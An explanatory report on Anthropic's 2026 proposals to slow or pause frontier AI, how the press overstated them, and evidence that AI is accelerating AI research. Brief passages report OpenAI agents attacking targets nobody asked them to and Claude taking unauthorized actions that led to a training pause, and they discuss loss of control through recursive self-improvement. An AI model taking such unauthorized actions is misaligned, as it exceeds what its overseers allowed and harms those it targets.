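# Anthropic's 2026 proposals to pause or slow AI development, and the Veja report of a global pause

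## What Veja reported and where the report came from

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions and write text and computer code. It is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and its shares were trading on the stock market by the end of November 2026. In 2026 the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published several statements on whether AI development should slow down or pause. Newspapers around the world covered them, often with the word "pause" in the headline.

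Veja, a Brazilian news magazine published by Grupo Abril, reportedly wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had proposed a global pause in AI development because the newest models show signs that they could escape human control. Much of that claim has a real basis, but Anthropic asked for less than it suggests and gave a different reason. The news was also probably five months old by then.

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A company produces such a model in a training run, which can last for months and uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust the billions of numbers inside the model until its output improves. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of the run, the model learns from an enormous body of text. A pause is a temporary stop to developing more capable frontier models. It would not by itself switch off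 the models people already use.

An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools and computers. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described it as industry shorthand for keeping the technology in line with human values. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrict or stop an AI system. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

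### The claim beside the AFP story

Searches have not found the November article. The only Veja piece on Anthropic they return from that month is about a postponed training run. But almost the same sentence appears elsewhere, with an earlier date. On Thursday 4 June 2026, Anthropic published a long essay, *When AI builds itself*, on its website. Agence France-Presse (AFP), a French news agency whose stories newspapers in many countries reprint, covered it in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas published the Portuguese version late that night as *Anthropic sugere pausa global no desenvolvimento da IA* (2026).

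| The claim attributed to Veja | AFP's Portuguese story of 4 June, in translation | Anthropic's essay of 4 June |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic proposed | Anthropic "proposed this Thursday" | Anthropic believed it would be good "to have the option" |
| a global pause in AI development | a global pause in the development of ever more powerful AI systems | to "slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" |
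| because the newest models show signs that they could escape human control | in the face of signs that the most recent models could escape human control | so that social structures and alignment research can keep up with the technology |
| The company is the San Francisco maker of Claude | The company develops the Claude models and has its seat in San Francisco | No comparable description |

The first two columns agree on every point, and the choice of verb also fits. *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (Pigman, 2026), the English article, said that the company had "suggested" a pause. The Portuguese text has *propôs* and the Spanish one, published in Costa Rica as CR Hoy's *Anthropic sugiere una pausa global en el desarrollo de la IA* (2026), has *propuso*, both meaning "proposed". The reason for the pause also became firmer in translation. The English article said that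 Anthropic suggested a pause "as" the latest models were beginning to show signs of possible escape, and "as" can mean "while" or "because". The Portuguese *diante de sinais*, "in the face of signs", allows only the second meaning, as does the claim about Veja.

That Veja's report came from AFP's June story is therefore an inference from matching text. Nobody has produced the page that would settle it.

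### Whose words the "signs of escape" are

The phrase about escape is AFP's. It appears in the opening sentence of Pigman's story, without quotation marks or attribution to Anthropic. The essay does not use the word "escape". Its authors, Marina Favaro, who heads Anthropic's research institute, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". They also wrote, "We are not there yet", referring to recursive self-improvement.

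Pigman's sentence is about existing models and signs that are already visible, whereas Favaro and Clark were writing about a future stage of development that they did not consider inevitable and that might raise a risk if it came.

One passage of the essay comes closer to AFP's wording. Favaro and Clark consider a future in which AI systems build their successors, and imagine the "rare occurrences of misalignment present in today's models" compounding from one generation to the next until people lose control. A reporter could summarize that as signs of a possible escape. But Favaro and Clark present it as one possibility. In another, the models are aligned well enough to find new solutions to the alignment problem, or wise enough to halt development if they cannot. They call the outcome one of the things they are "least certain about".

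The rest of Pigman's story is more careful than its first line. It includes the full sentence about the "option to slow or temporarily pause" and explains that a real pause would need several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could check. However, Favaro and Clark had written that a slowdown would probably be good *if it were possible to effectively slow* the technology, and Pigman reported their approval without that condition.

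The Portuguese translator also dropped "frontier" from the quotation about the option to pause, so Anthropic appears to want the option to pause "the development of AI" in general, although the translation's previous paragraph does mention a slowdown in cutting-edge AI. The translation also omits the admission that recursive self-improvement had not yet arrived. A Brazilian who read only this version could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wanted all AI work to stop because its models were slipping out of control.

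Some editors who reprinted the story went further and attributed the reporter's phrase to the company. Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) runs the same English text under a subheading in which the company warns that advanced systems "increasingly show signs of escaping human control", without the story's "could". In southern Brazil, the summary under Correio do Povo's *Anthropic sugere pausa global no desenvolvimento da IA* describes the company as stressing that a coordinated initiative could prevent an escape from human control.

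The "global pause" half of the claim also appeared outside AFP's reporting. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) ran in Fortune under a headline in which the company "urges a global pause on development". Scientific American gave a short and accurate version. Its report opens with the idea that frontier companies should be *ready* to slow down and, as Anthropic had, ties the risk of losing control to recursive self-improvement.

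By autumn, more evidence supported the phrase about signs than in June. In September, Amodei cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. This may partly explain why a sentence from June could pass for new in November, but it cannot have been Anthropic's reason in an essay published months earlier.

### What Anthropic said, and when

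Four dates matter, and Anthropic's position on a pause sounds different at each of them.

- 4 June 2026. Favaro and Clark publish *When AI builds itself*. They ask for an option to pause, meaning the agreements and checks that would make a pause possible, whether or not anyone ever uses it. They add that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.
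- 12 September 2026. The subject is now pacing: slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work keeps up, without stopping training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says outright that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The essay itself bears only the month. The day comes from press coverage, such as a Bloomberg story that ran in Brazil as InfoMoney's *Amodei, Altman e Musk afirmam que é hora de desacelerar avanços* (2026), in which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk join the call to slow down.
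- 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes legislation instead, including a speed limit, which is a rule that sets a minimum wait or a maximum step between one model and the next. This essay also bears only the month, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote on 1 December that it had appeared "yesterday".
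- 7 December 2026. News outlets report that Amodei would back a pause on one condition. According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, it would have to be a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and Amodei warned against the United States delaying alone. Reuters covered the same remarks in a story that ran in Pakistan as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

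The company's research institute published the June essay. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the September and November essays in the first person and published them on his personal website, although both also announce commitments by the company. "Anthropic proposed" can therefore refer to more than one kind of document. If the Veja report did appear in November, it came out in the same month that Amodei explicitly rejected a pause. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, singled out the sentence rejecting a pause as one of his main disagreements with the essay.

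The 7 December remarks are closer to the June essay than to the November one, because in both the remarks and the June essay, a pause depends on others verifiably stopping too.

### Veja's other headlines on Anthropic

Veja ran at least three other pieces that a reader could mistake for the one in question, or blend into it.

The earliest report, *Estamos em perigo?* ("Are we in danger?") (Segalla, 2026), covered Anthropic's prospectus on 29 September, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to the summary under the headline, Anthropic admits that advanced systems may escape human control and cause catastrophic harm. Companies have to tell investors what could go wrong in a prospectus, so the admission is about possible risks and is weak evidence that anyone had seen a model begin to escape. Neither the headline nor the summary mentions a pause.

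On 30 November, VEJA published *Treinamento de próxima IA avançada da Anthropic é adiado; saiba motivo* (2026), "Training of Anthropic's next advanced AI is postponed; find out why". The article has the right month and concerns a company stopping something, but Anthropic had postponed only a single training run of its own, which was not a global pause. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

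The third piece, *CEO da Anthropic apoia pausa mundial da IA se a China participar* (Andrade, 2026), reported that the company's chief executive supports a worldwide pause if China takes part, but it appeared in the wrong month, on 7 December. Its summary mentions fears about the growing capabilities of AI systems but not escape. Correio do Povo ran the identical headline with almost the same summary, so both newsrooms probably worked from shared agency copy. That makes it more plausible that a Veja article could repeat AFP's wording closely.

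Other Brazilian outlets ran similar headlines. On 23 September, Estado de Minas published an AFP story under the headline *Anthropic diz que freará evolução da IA quando necessário* (2026), "Anthropic says it will brake AI's evolution when necessary". That is a promise about the company's own conduct, but a reader skimming the news could easily remember it as a call for everyone to stop.

AFP's June story is the most likely source because, unlike any of these headlines and summaries, it combines a proposal, a global pause and signs of escape as the reason. Its date doesn't match, but Veja may have published the June copy late, or someone who passed the report on may have attached the wrong month to it. A reader could also have merged Segalla's "escape" with a headline about a pause, which would explain the report without assuming a lost article.

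## An option to pause: Anthropic's statement of 4 June 2026

Most of the essay that Anthropic published on 4 June consists of figures on how much of the company's work Claude now does and scenarios for the next few years. Favaro and Clark present the proposal about pausing only at the end, in five paragraphs under the heading "What should we do?". All the headlines about a pause are based on those paragraphs, and their exact wording matters.

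### What Favaro and Clark wrote

Anthropic begins by saying that a slowdown would probably be good if anyone could actually achieve one, a condition that AFP left out of its report. It then warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. At this point, Anthropic has not claimed that an effective slowdown is possible. It adds that without some global way to coordinate, companies and governments will have to make hard decisions about safety under competitive pressure.

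In the statement's second paragraph, Anthropic proposes an option to slow or pause frontier development. The Anthropic Institute, the company's research institute, will do research with others and "take actions" towards the systems that would make a slowdown or pause credible. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the company did not say which actions. These systems would let developers check that others around the world had stopped or slowed, and would prevent any developer from secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. The next sentence is the only one about how Anthropic itself would behave. If such systems existed, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

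The third paragraph lists what a real pause would require. In the fourth, Favaro and Clark say this is not necessarily impossible in principle and point to a nuclear arms treaty, but they concede that such arrangements took decades to build and that there is not that much time with AI. They also consider a pause by a single lab, which Anthropic could have begun on its own. This is "achievable immediately", they write, but it would accomplish much less, because it would change who is in front without starting the wider deliberation they want. The statement ends with a promise to organize conversations with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies in the coming months, and to publish what comes out of them.

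Governments have a small role in the essay. The developers verify one another, while governments appear as parties under pressure and as participants in the conversations. OpenAI had argued one day earlier, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer discussed alongside the essay, that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single lab or interest group should decide how fast AI advances. The two positions are not strictly opposed, since Favaro and Clark never say who should decide. Clark gave governments a larger role when he spoke to the BBC's Newsnight programme that Thursday. According to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site that carried the BBC's report, he said that people need to keep control of AI through government policy and that the world would eventually need new regulations.

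### The conditions and the gaps

According to Favaro and Clark, a meaningful slowdown or pause requires several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each lab must also be able to verify that the others have stopped. A deal among only American companies would therefore not be enough, nor would a deal between American and Chinese companies if neither side could check on the other.

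Favaro and Clark add that the terms of a pause must specify what would trigger it, what would end it and who would rule on disputes, but they don't specify any of these themselves. The stated purpose of the pause is to let society and alignment research keep up, so it should presumably end once they have done so. But Favaro and Clark don't say how to measure that, and their proposal contains nothing a government could put into law.

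The essay also leaves some questions open without acknowledging them. It says "temporarily" but does not suggest how long. It asks for "multiple" labs rather than all of them, so it is unclear whether the arrangement would survive if one leading developer refused to join. It also does not define what would stop. A ban on large training runs might still let a company use its existing models to run thousands of small experiments on better training methods, which is the kind of automated research the essay warns about.

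An earlier appeal was more specific about who should pause and for how long. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter with tens of thousands of signatures. The institute asked all frontier labs to stop developing powerful new models for six months, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development*. Scientific American asked Anthropic how its brake would work and got no reply.

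### Option, promise, expectation, call

Much of the confusion about the essay comes from treating different kinds of statement as the same.

| Kind of statement | What the speaker is saying | What would count as going back on it |
|---|---|---|
| Call to pause now | Developers should stop building more capable frontier models, starting now | Carrying on as before |
| Option to pause | The agreements and checks that make a pause possible should exist, whether or not anyone uses them | Neglecting or opposing those agreements and checks |
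| Conditional promise | "We will pause if this condition is met" | The condition is met and the speaker carries on |
| Expectation | "We think we would pause if this condition were met" | Strictly, nothing: if the condition is met and the speaker carries on, the forecast was wrong |

Favaro and Clark ask for an option to pause and state an expectation, but they do not call for a pause now. Their firm promises are about research, meetings and publication, and none of them limits what Anthropic may build.

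Anthropic stated only an expectation, so if rivals stopped and it carried on, it would be embarrassingly wrong about itself but would not have broken a pledge. The forecast also depends on somebody building the checking systems, and then on the other leading developers slowing or stopping in a way those systems can confirm. Neither had happened by 4 June, so the sentence did not require Anthropic to do anything that day. Because the wording is "slow down or temporarily pause", slowing down would be enough to satisfy it.

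Even if every frontier company adopted the same sentence word for word, they could all keep training at full speed, each waiting for the others, or all stop, without contradicting themselves. Only an agreement with a common start would get them from training to stopping, which is probably why Favaro and Clark want the labs to stop under the same conditions.

Clark's own explanations fit the idea of a pause as an option. He told Newsnight that the AI industry has a gas pedal and no brake pedal, a remark Pigman included in the AFP story. Two weeks later, in The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), a BBC podcast, he said that Anthropic wanted to "build that brake pedal" and placed any actual pause "in the future". When Anderson Cooper of CNN asked whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause, Clark answered that the company had built powerful technology and was "going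 to keep building it".

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence (AI more competent than humans across the board), quoted that answer in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* (2026). The title is correct, and the group also argued that the vagueness is deliberate and lets Anthropic please both people who fear the technology and people who want it faster, without committing to anything. It made the same complaint about OpenAI. Within days of the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleague Jakub Pachocki had proposed an international organization that would make it possible to slow frontier development when needed, but like Anthropic, they did not call for a slowdown.

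Commenters under ControlAI's post thought this unfair. They quoted the rest of Clark's CNN answer, in which he said that the world might at some point want to take its foot off the gas and spread the scientific advances it already has. They also argued that wanting the option to pause is a clear position. Someone who expects AI to go well, given sensible precautions, can count the ability to pause among those precautions and still think that stopping today would sacrifice enormous benefits. People who expect disaster on the present course will find that ability useful but inadequate, because a pause may no longer work by the time the warning signs are clear. If the commenters are right, ControlAI mainly disagrees with Anthropic about how dangerous the present course is. That seems true of most of the dispute, but the essay should still have specified what would trigger a pause and how long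 it would last, since even a committed supporter of the option would need to know.

### Which headlines fit

The Philadelphia Inquirer comes closest to the text with its headline that Anthropic urges coordination "to allow for a 'pause' in AI development if risks grow", which describes creating an option to pause.

Reuters' first version was almost as good. Arab News preserves it as *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026), and its full headline ends with "if risks rise". A plan to halt is again an option, although "halt" is stronger than slowing or temporarily pausing. But the story's opening sentence describes labs slowing or pausing if AI systems begin to improve themselves faster than society can manage the risks. That condition is a specific trigger. Favaro and Clark had said a pause needed one, but did not give one. The Inquirer's "if risks grow" makes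 the same mistake to a lesser degree.

By 6 June Reuters had a stronger headline, which Dawn ran in Pakistan as *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* (2026). A forum post with the same title links to the Reuters page, and the URL still contains the words of the earlier headline, so Reuters seems to have retitled its original story. The new headline describes a call to pause now, but in the story's first sentence Anthropic only asks the labs to *consider* a coordinated, verifiable pause.

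The Wall Street Journal's article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted, opens by saying that Anthropic called on the top labs "to weigh slowing the pace of development". This is nearly right, but Favaro and Clark wanted to make slowing possible, which comes before weighing whether to do it. The article goes on to describe the proposed agreement and checks accurately. Semafor wrote that Anthropic had "called for a slowdown in global AI development". This overstates the essay, which wanted the option to slow down, but it correctly refers to slowing, and the same short item quotes the essay's sentence about the option.

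The AFP and Fortune headlines inaccurately describe Anthropic's statement as a call for a global pause. In the body of the Fortune article, Nolan wrote that Anthropic advocated a pause "but only if" several labs in several countries agreed to stop. This is more accurate than the headline, but it presents what a pause would need in order to work as a condition for Anthropic's support.

Some outlets strengthened the agency copy further. Newstalk ZB, a New Zealand radio station, published a version of Pigman's story online in which Anthropic "has called for" a pause, where the original had "suggested" one. This version also applies the pause to AI systems in general instead of the most powerful ones, and says the latest models "show" signs of possible escape, where the original said they were only beginning to. Gizmodo wrote that Anthropic was urging a "unilateral" slowdown, which Favaro and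 Clark had said would accomplish little. The writer evidently meant something like "universal", since the article later refers to unilateral agreement among developers around the world.

The stronger reading persisted into mid-June, when Tham (2026) wrote in a Straits Times column, *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?*, that the company had called for a global pause. A day later, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) said Anthropic was calling on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. An analyst came closer to the text in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, describing the proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control.

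### The marketing charge

Anthropic closed a funding round in May at a valuation of $965 billion, and on Monday 1 June it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. It published the essay that Thursday. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted the sequence and recalled that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or promoting a product by stressing how dangerous it is. According to the Wall Street Journal, the skeptics' favourite example was Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all boarding the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement.

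The charge of hype is more plausible for the essay's data than for its proposal. Prospective shareholders learn that the product is good when they read that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, but the company's expectation that it will slow or stop under certain conditions is a risk to their investment. Gizmodo's writer used the share sale to explain the essay's hedging, since a listed company has to answer to its shareholders and few of them regard slowing down as a winning strategy. On that view, the sale weakened the proposal.

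Another accusation is that a pause would benefit whichever company is ahead. Futurism called the timing convenient because Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI as the world's most valuable AI company. The accusation has some merit, since a coordinated pause would tend to preserve the ranking, and the top companies could keep selling their existing models. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic's sales were on course to reach a yearly rate of $50 billion by the end of June, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Favaro and Clark do not discuss this advantage. But the leading company could not impose the pause they proposed, because rivals would have to accept its terms and could inspect them.

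David Sacks, a venture capitalist and informal adviser to President Trump, made a broader complaint before the essay appeared, accusing Anthropic's leaders of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that they wanted regulation in order to hold back competitors. He feared it could end in a ban on open-source models, which other organizations can use and develop far more cheaply. Anthropic rejects the description. The June text offers little support for the accusation, because it proposes no regulation.

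Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's statement was "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. He also put the chance of any slowdown at zero. If he is right, Anthropic will never have to do what it said it would do in a coordinated slowdown. Critics could also point out that in February the company dropped a pledge to hold back models that it could not show to be safe.

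The dates show that Anthropic did not invent the subject to go with the share sale. When it founded the Institute, it had already asked who should be told if AI systems began to improve themselves, and how those systems should be governed. In the research agenda it later published for the Institute, Anthropic promised more detail on how AI had sped up its own work, along with ideas about what recursive self-improvement would mean. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered that agenda on 7 May, more than three weeks before the filing. Clark also lamented the lack of a coordinated global slowdown in a London lecture that month. The dates do not rule out that Anthropic chose the week of publication with the sale in mind, because a company that files on 1 June has been preparing to file for some time. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, found "some marketing, and a lot of very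 sincere beliefs" in the essay, along with a bit of navel-gazing, and the evidence supports his view better than that of either the cynics or the company.

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17 percent above the offer price, according to *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny* (Linford, 2026). Later that month, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable. The timing is only weak evidence that Anthropic had talked of pausing to help the share sale, because ControlAI's post quotes him describing a pause as the "most extreme" version of an "extreme position" two years earlier, before the company had public shareholders.

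### What came of the promised conversations

Anthropic's only unconditional promise was to hold conversations about recursive self-improvement and coordination and to publish the results. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Clark said the company liked to "socialize the concept" early and wanted lawmakers to know about recursive self-improvement before they began hearing about it in earnest.

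Reuters asked OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and the French company Mistral whether they would join the call, and none responded immediately. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, said it looked forward to an invitation if Anthropic was sincere. It also doubted that research into verification would help much. Its members had once tried to set up a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and had found that getting rival states to commit to it was much harder than knowing what to do.

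Anthropic does not appear to have published any account of these conversations by the end of November. In mid-November, the newest entries on its *Announcements* page were about the share sale, new models and a science programme, though the Institute may have held meetings without announcing them there.

On 4 August the White House, rather than Anthropic, brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Favaro and Clark had wanted policymakers and AI companies to meet, along with researchers and civil society, but this meeting aimed to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Anthropic did suspend some of its own training that summer, but it was reacting to unauthorized actions by Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some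 AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and had no agreement with rivals to do so.

Anthropic did somewhat better on its promise to help build the systems for a credible pause. In September Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access. He called them the key step in making any commitment about pace verifiable. He also gave governments the central role in international coordination, where Favaro and Clark had left the checking to developers. A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. By the end of November, Amodei reported that the evaluators had started work and that the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for AI incidents. The evaluators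 can inspect only one company in one country, and an incident hotline gives neither government a way to check whether the other's labs have stopped training.

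## Recursive self-improvement: the evidence behind the statement

Favaro and Clark wanted an option to pause because they thought AI research was heading toward full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system could build the next one without human help. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, I. J. Good argued as early as 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea further in the 2000s and 2010s.

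AI that helps researchers develop AI is not recursively improving itself if the work still needs a person, even if the AI does 99 percent of it. A researcher who has Claude write and run an experiment still decides which experiment is worth running and whether to believe the result. In June, Anthropic thought it was probably heading for an intermediate stage in which AI does most of the development work while people set the directions and judge the results.

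### The argument in four premises

Favaro and Clark never set out their argument as a list, but it comes to this:

1. AI is already speeding up the development of AI.
2. If the trend continues, AI systems may become able to build their own successors.
3. Such systems would raise the risk that people lose control of AI.
4. Extra time before that point would lower the risk.

If all four premises hold, it makes sense to want the ability to slow down. Nearly all the figures in the June essay relate to the first two.

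### Is AI speeding up AI development?

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's new code, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because other software, rather than people, generated some of the remainder.

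The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. They reported that many employees thought Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was now about as good, though not all agreed.

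In March, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams about how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and an earlier trial gives good reason to agree. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, randomly chose which tasks programmers could use AI on. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower.

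That trial used much weaker models, and METR has since tried to repeat it. By February 2026, developers were holding back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so METR (2026) concluded that its new estimate of the speed-up was probably too low. In May, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and question framing, and repeated that people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. The answer of four times is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's researchers find Claude very useful, but not a reliable measure of how much faster they work.

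### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

The time saved by speeding up one part of a job is limited by how much of the total time that part takes. This is known in computing as Amdahl's law, and Favaro and Clark raised it themselves because human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of the code. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times faster, the whole job runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

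Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does 80 hours of that work eight times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 10, so the project takes 30 hours in total and is finished about 3.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the project would be finished at most 5 times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up of that share | Speed-up of the whole | Limit, however fast the AI |
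|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 8 times | 3.3 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 8 times | 5.9 times | 20 times |

Anthropic's 80 percent can't be used as the share in this formula, because it is a percentage of lines of code and the share is measured in hours of work. The research group Epoch AI has divided AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, only some of which are writing code. Researchers also choose directions, design approaches and interpret results, so Claude could write all of Anthropic's code without doing most of a researcher's weekly work.

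Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, considered what an eightfold increase in code implies. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If each piece of research still needed the same amount of code, the amount of research could at most double, and so could the amount of code. Code rose eightfold, so researchers must now be writing more of it for each piece of research, and the question is how much the extra code is worth.

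Kwa calculated the answer with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula in which more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The factor falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code.

The real figure could be lower for several reasons. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and the programmers in METR's early trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. A value in the middle of that range would bring Kwa's estimate down to about 2. Researchers may also be asking for things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other, or they may just enjoy using AI. Kwa settled on about 2.5 times, counting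 only the help with code.

But testing ideas also takes chips, so a researcher who gets 2.5 times as much done makes the models improve less than 2.5 times as fast. Kwa used a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than compute. Under that rule, even 2.8 times the research output makes progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's figures on code show the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". That was a fair reading of the code figures alone, but stronger evidence came in November.

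### METR's assessment and Anthropic's threshold

METR measured how fast the models themselves improved, which avoided the problem of counting code. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

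The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did previously. But the estimate depends a good deal on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the benchmarks and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

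Unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at public models could see a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

Progress could also have sped up for reasons unrelated to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is close to the result of applying Greenblatt's rule to Kwa's estimate of 2.8. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, since Kwa used the spring's code figures.

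Outsiders cannot check METR's guess that AI is causing the faster progress, so they have to trust its judgment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR took no payment from Anthropic and had the right to say when redactions affected its findings.

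Evidence from OpenAI offers some support. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. But its researchers had gained more compute and were also using its coding agent more, so it's unclear how much of the increase was due to AI.

AI is speeding up AI development, at least at Anthropic, so the first premise holds. The main dispute is about how large the speed-up is. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

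It is even less certain how much faster the researchers themselves are working. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, worked backwards from METR's doubling in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She argued that if AI has doubled overall progress, researchers must be working four to nine times faster, and perhaps ten times by now, because they use up the easy improvements sooner. Under the rule Kwa used, the same doubling would require researchers to work only about 3.5 times faster. Both figures are calculated rather than measured, and they differ because of different assumptions about how much progress depends on chips.

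Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarized it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research could plausibly be the cause.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less firm. Its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the speed-up could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's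 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In the first week of November, Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended prospectus of 10 November, it said that it had done so. Anthropic based this judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, because expecting a doubling is enough. By basing the judgement on expectations, Anthropic did not concede Cotra's point that, on METR's figures, it had probably crossed the threshold already.

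The threshold concerns speed, so Anthropic could meet it with people still choosing every research direction. The November statement was therefore not an announcement of recursive self-improvement.

### Could AI build its own successor?

To replace researchers, a model would have to choose good problems, come up with ideas and notice when it has reached a dead end. Favaro and Clark conceded that Claude was still far behind people at choosing goals, but argued that it was catching up.

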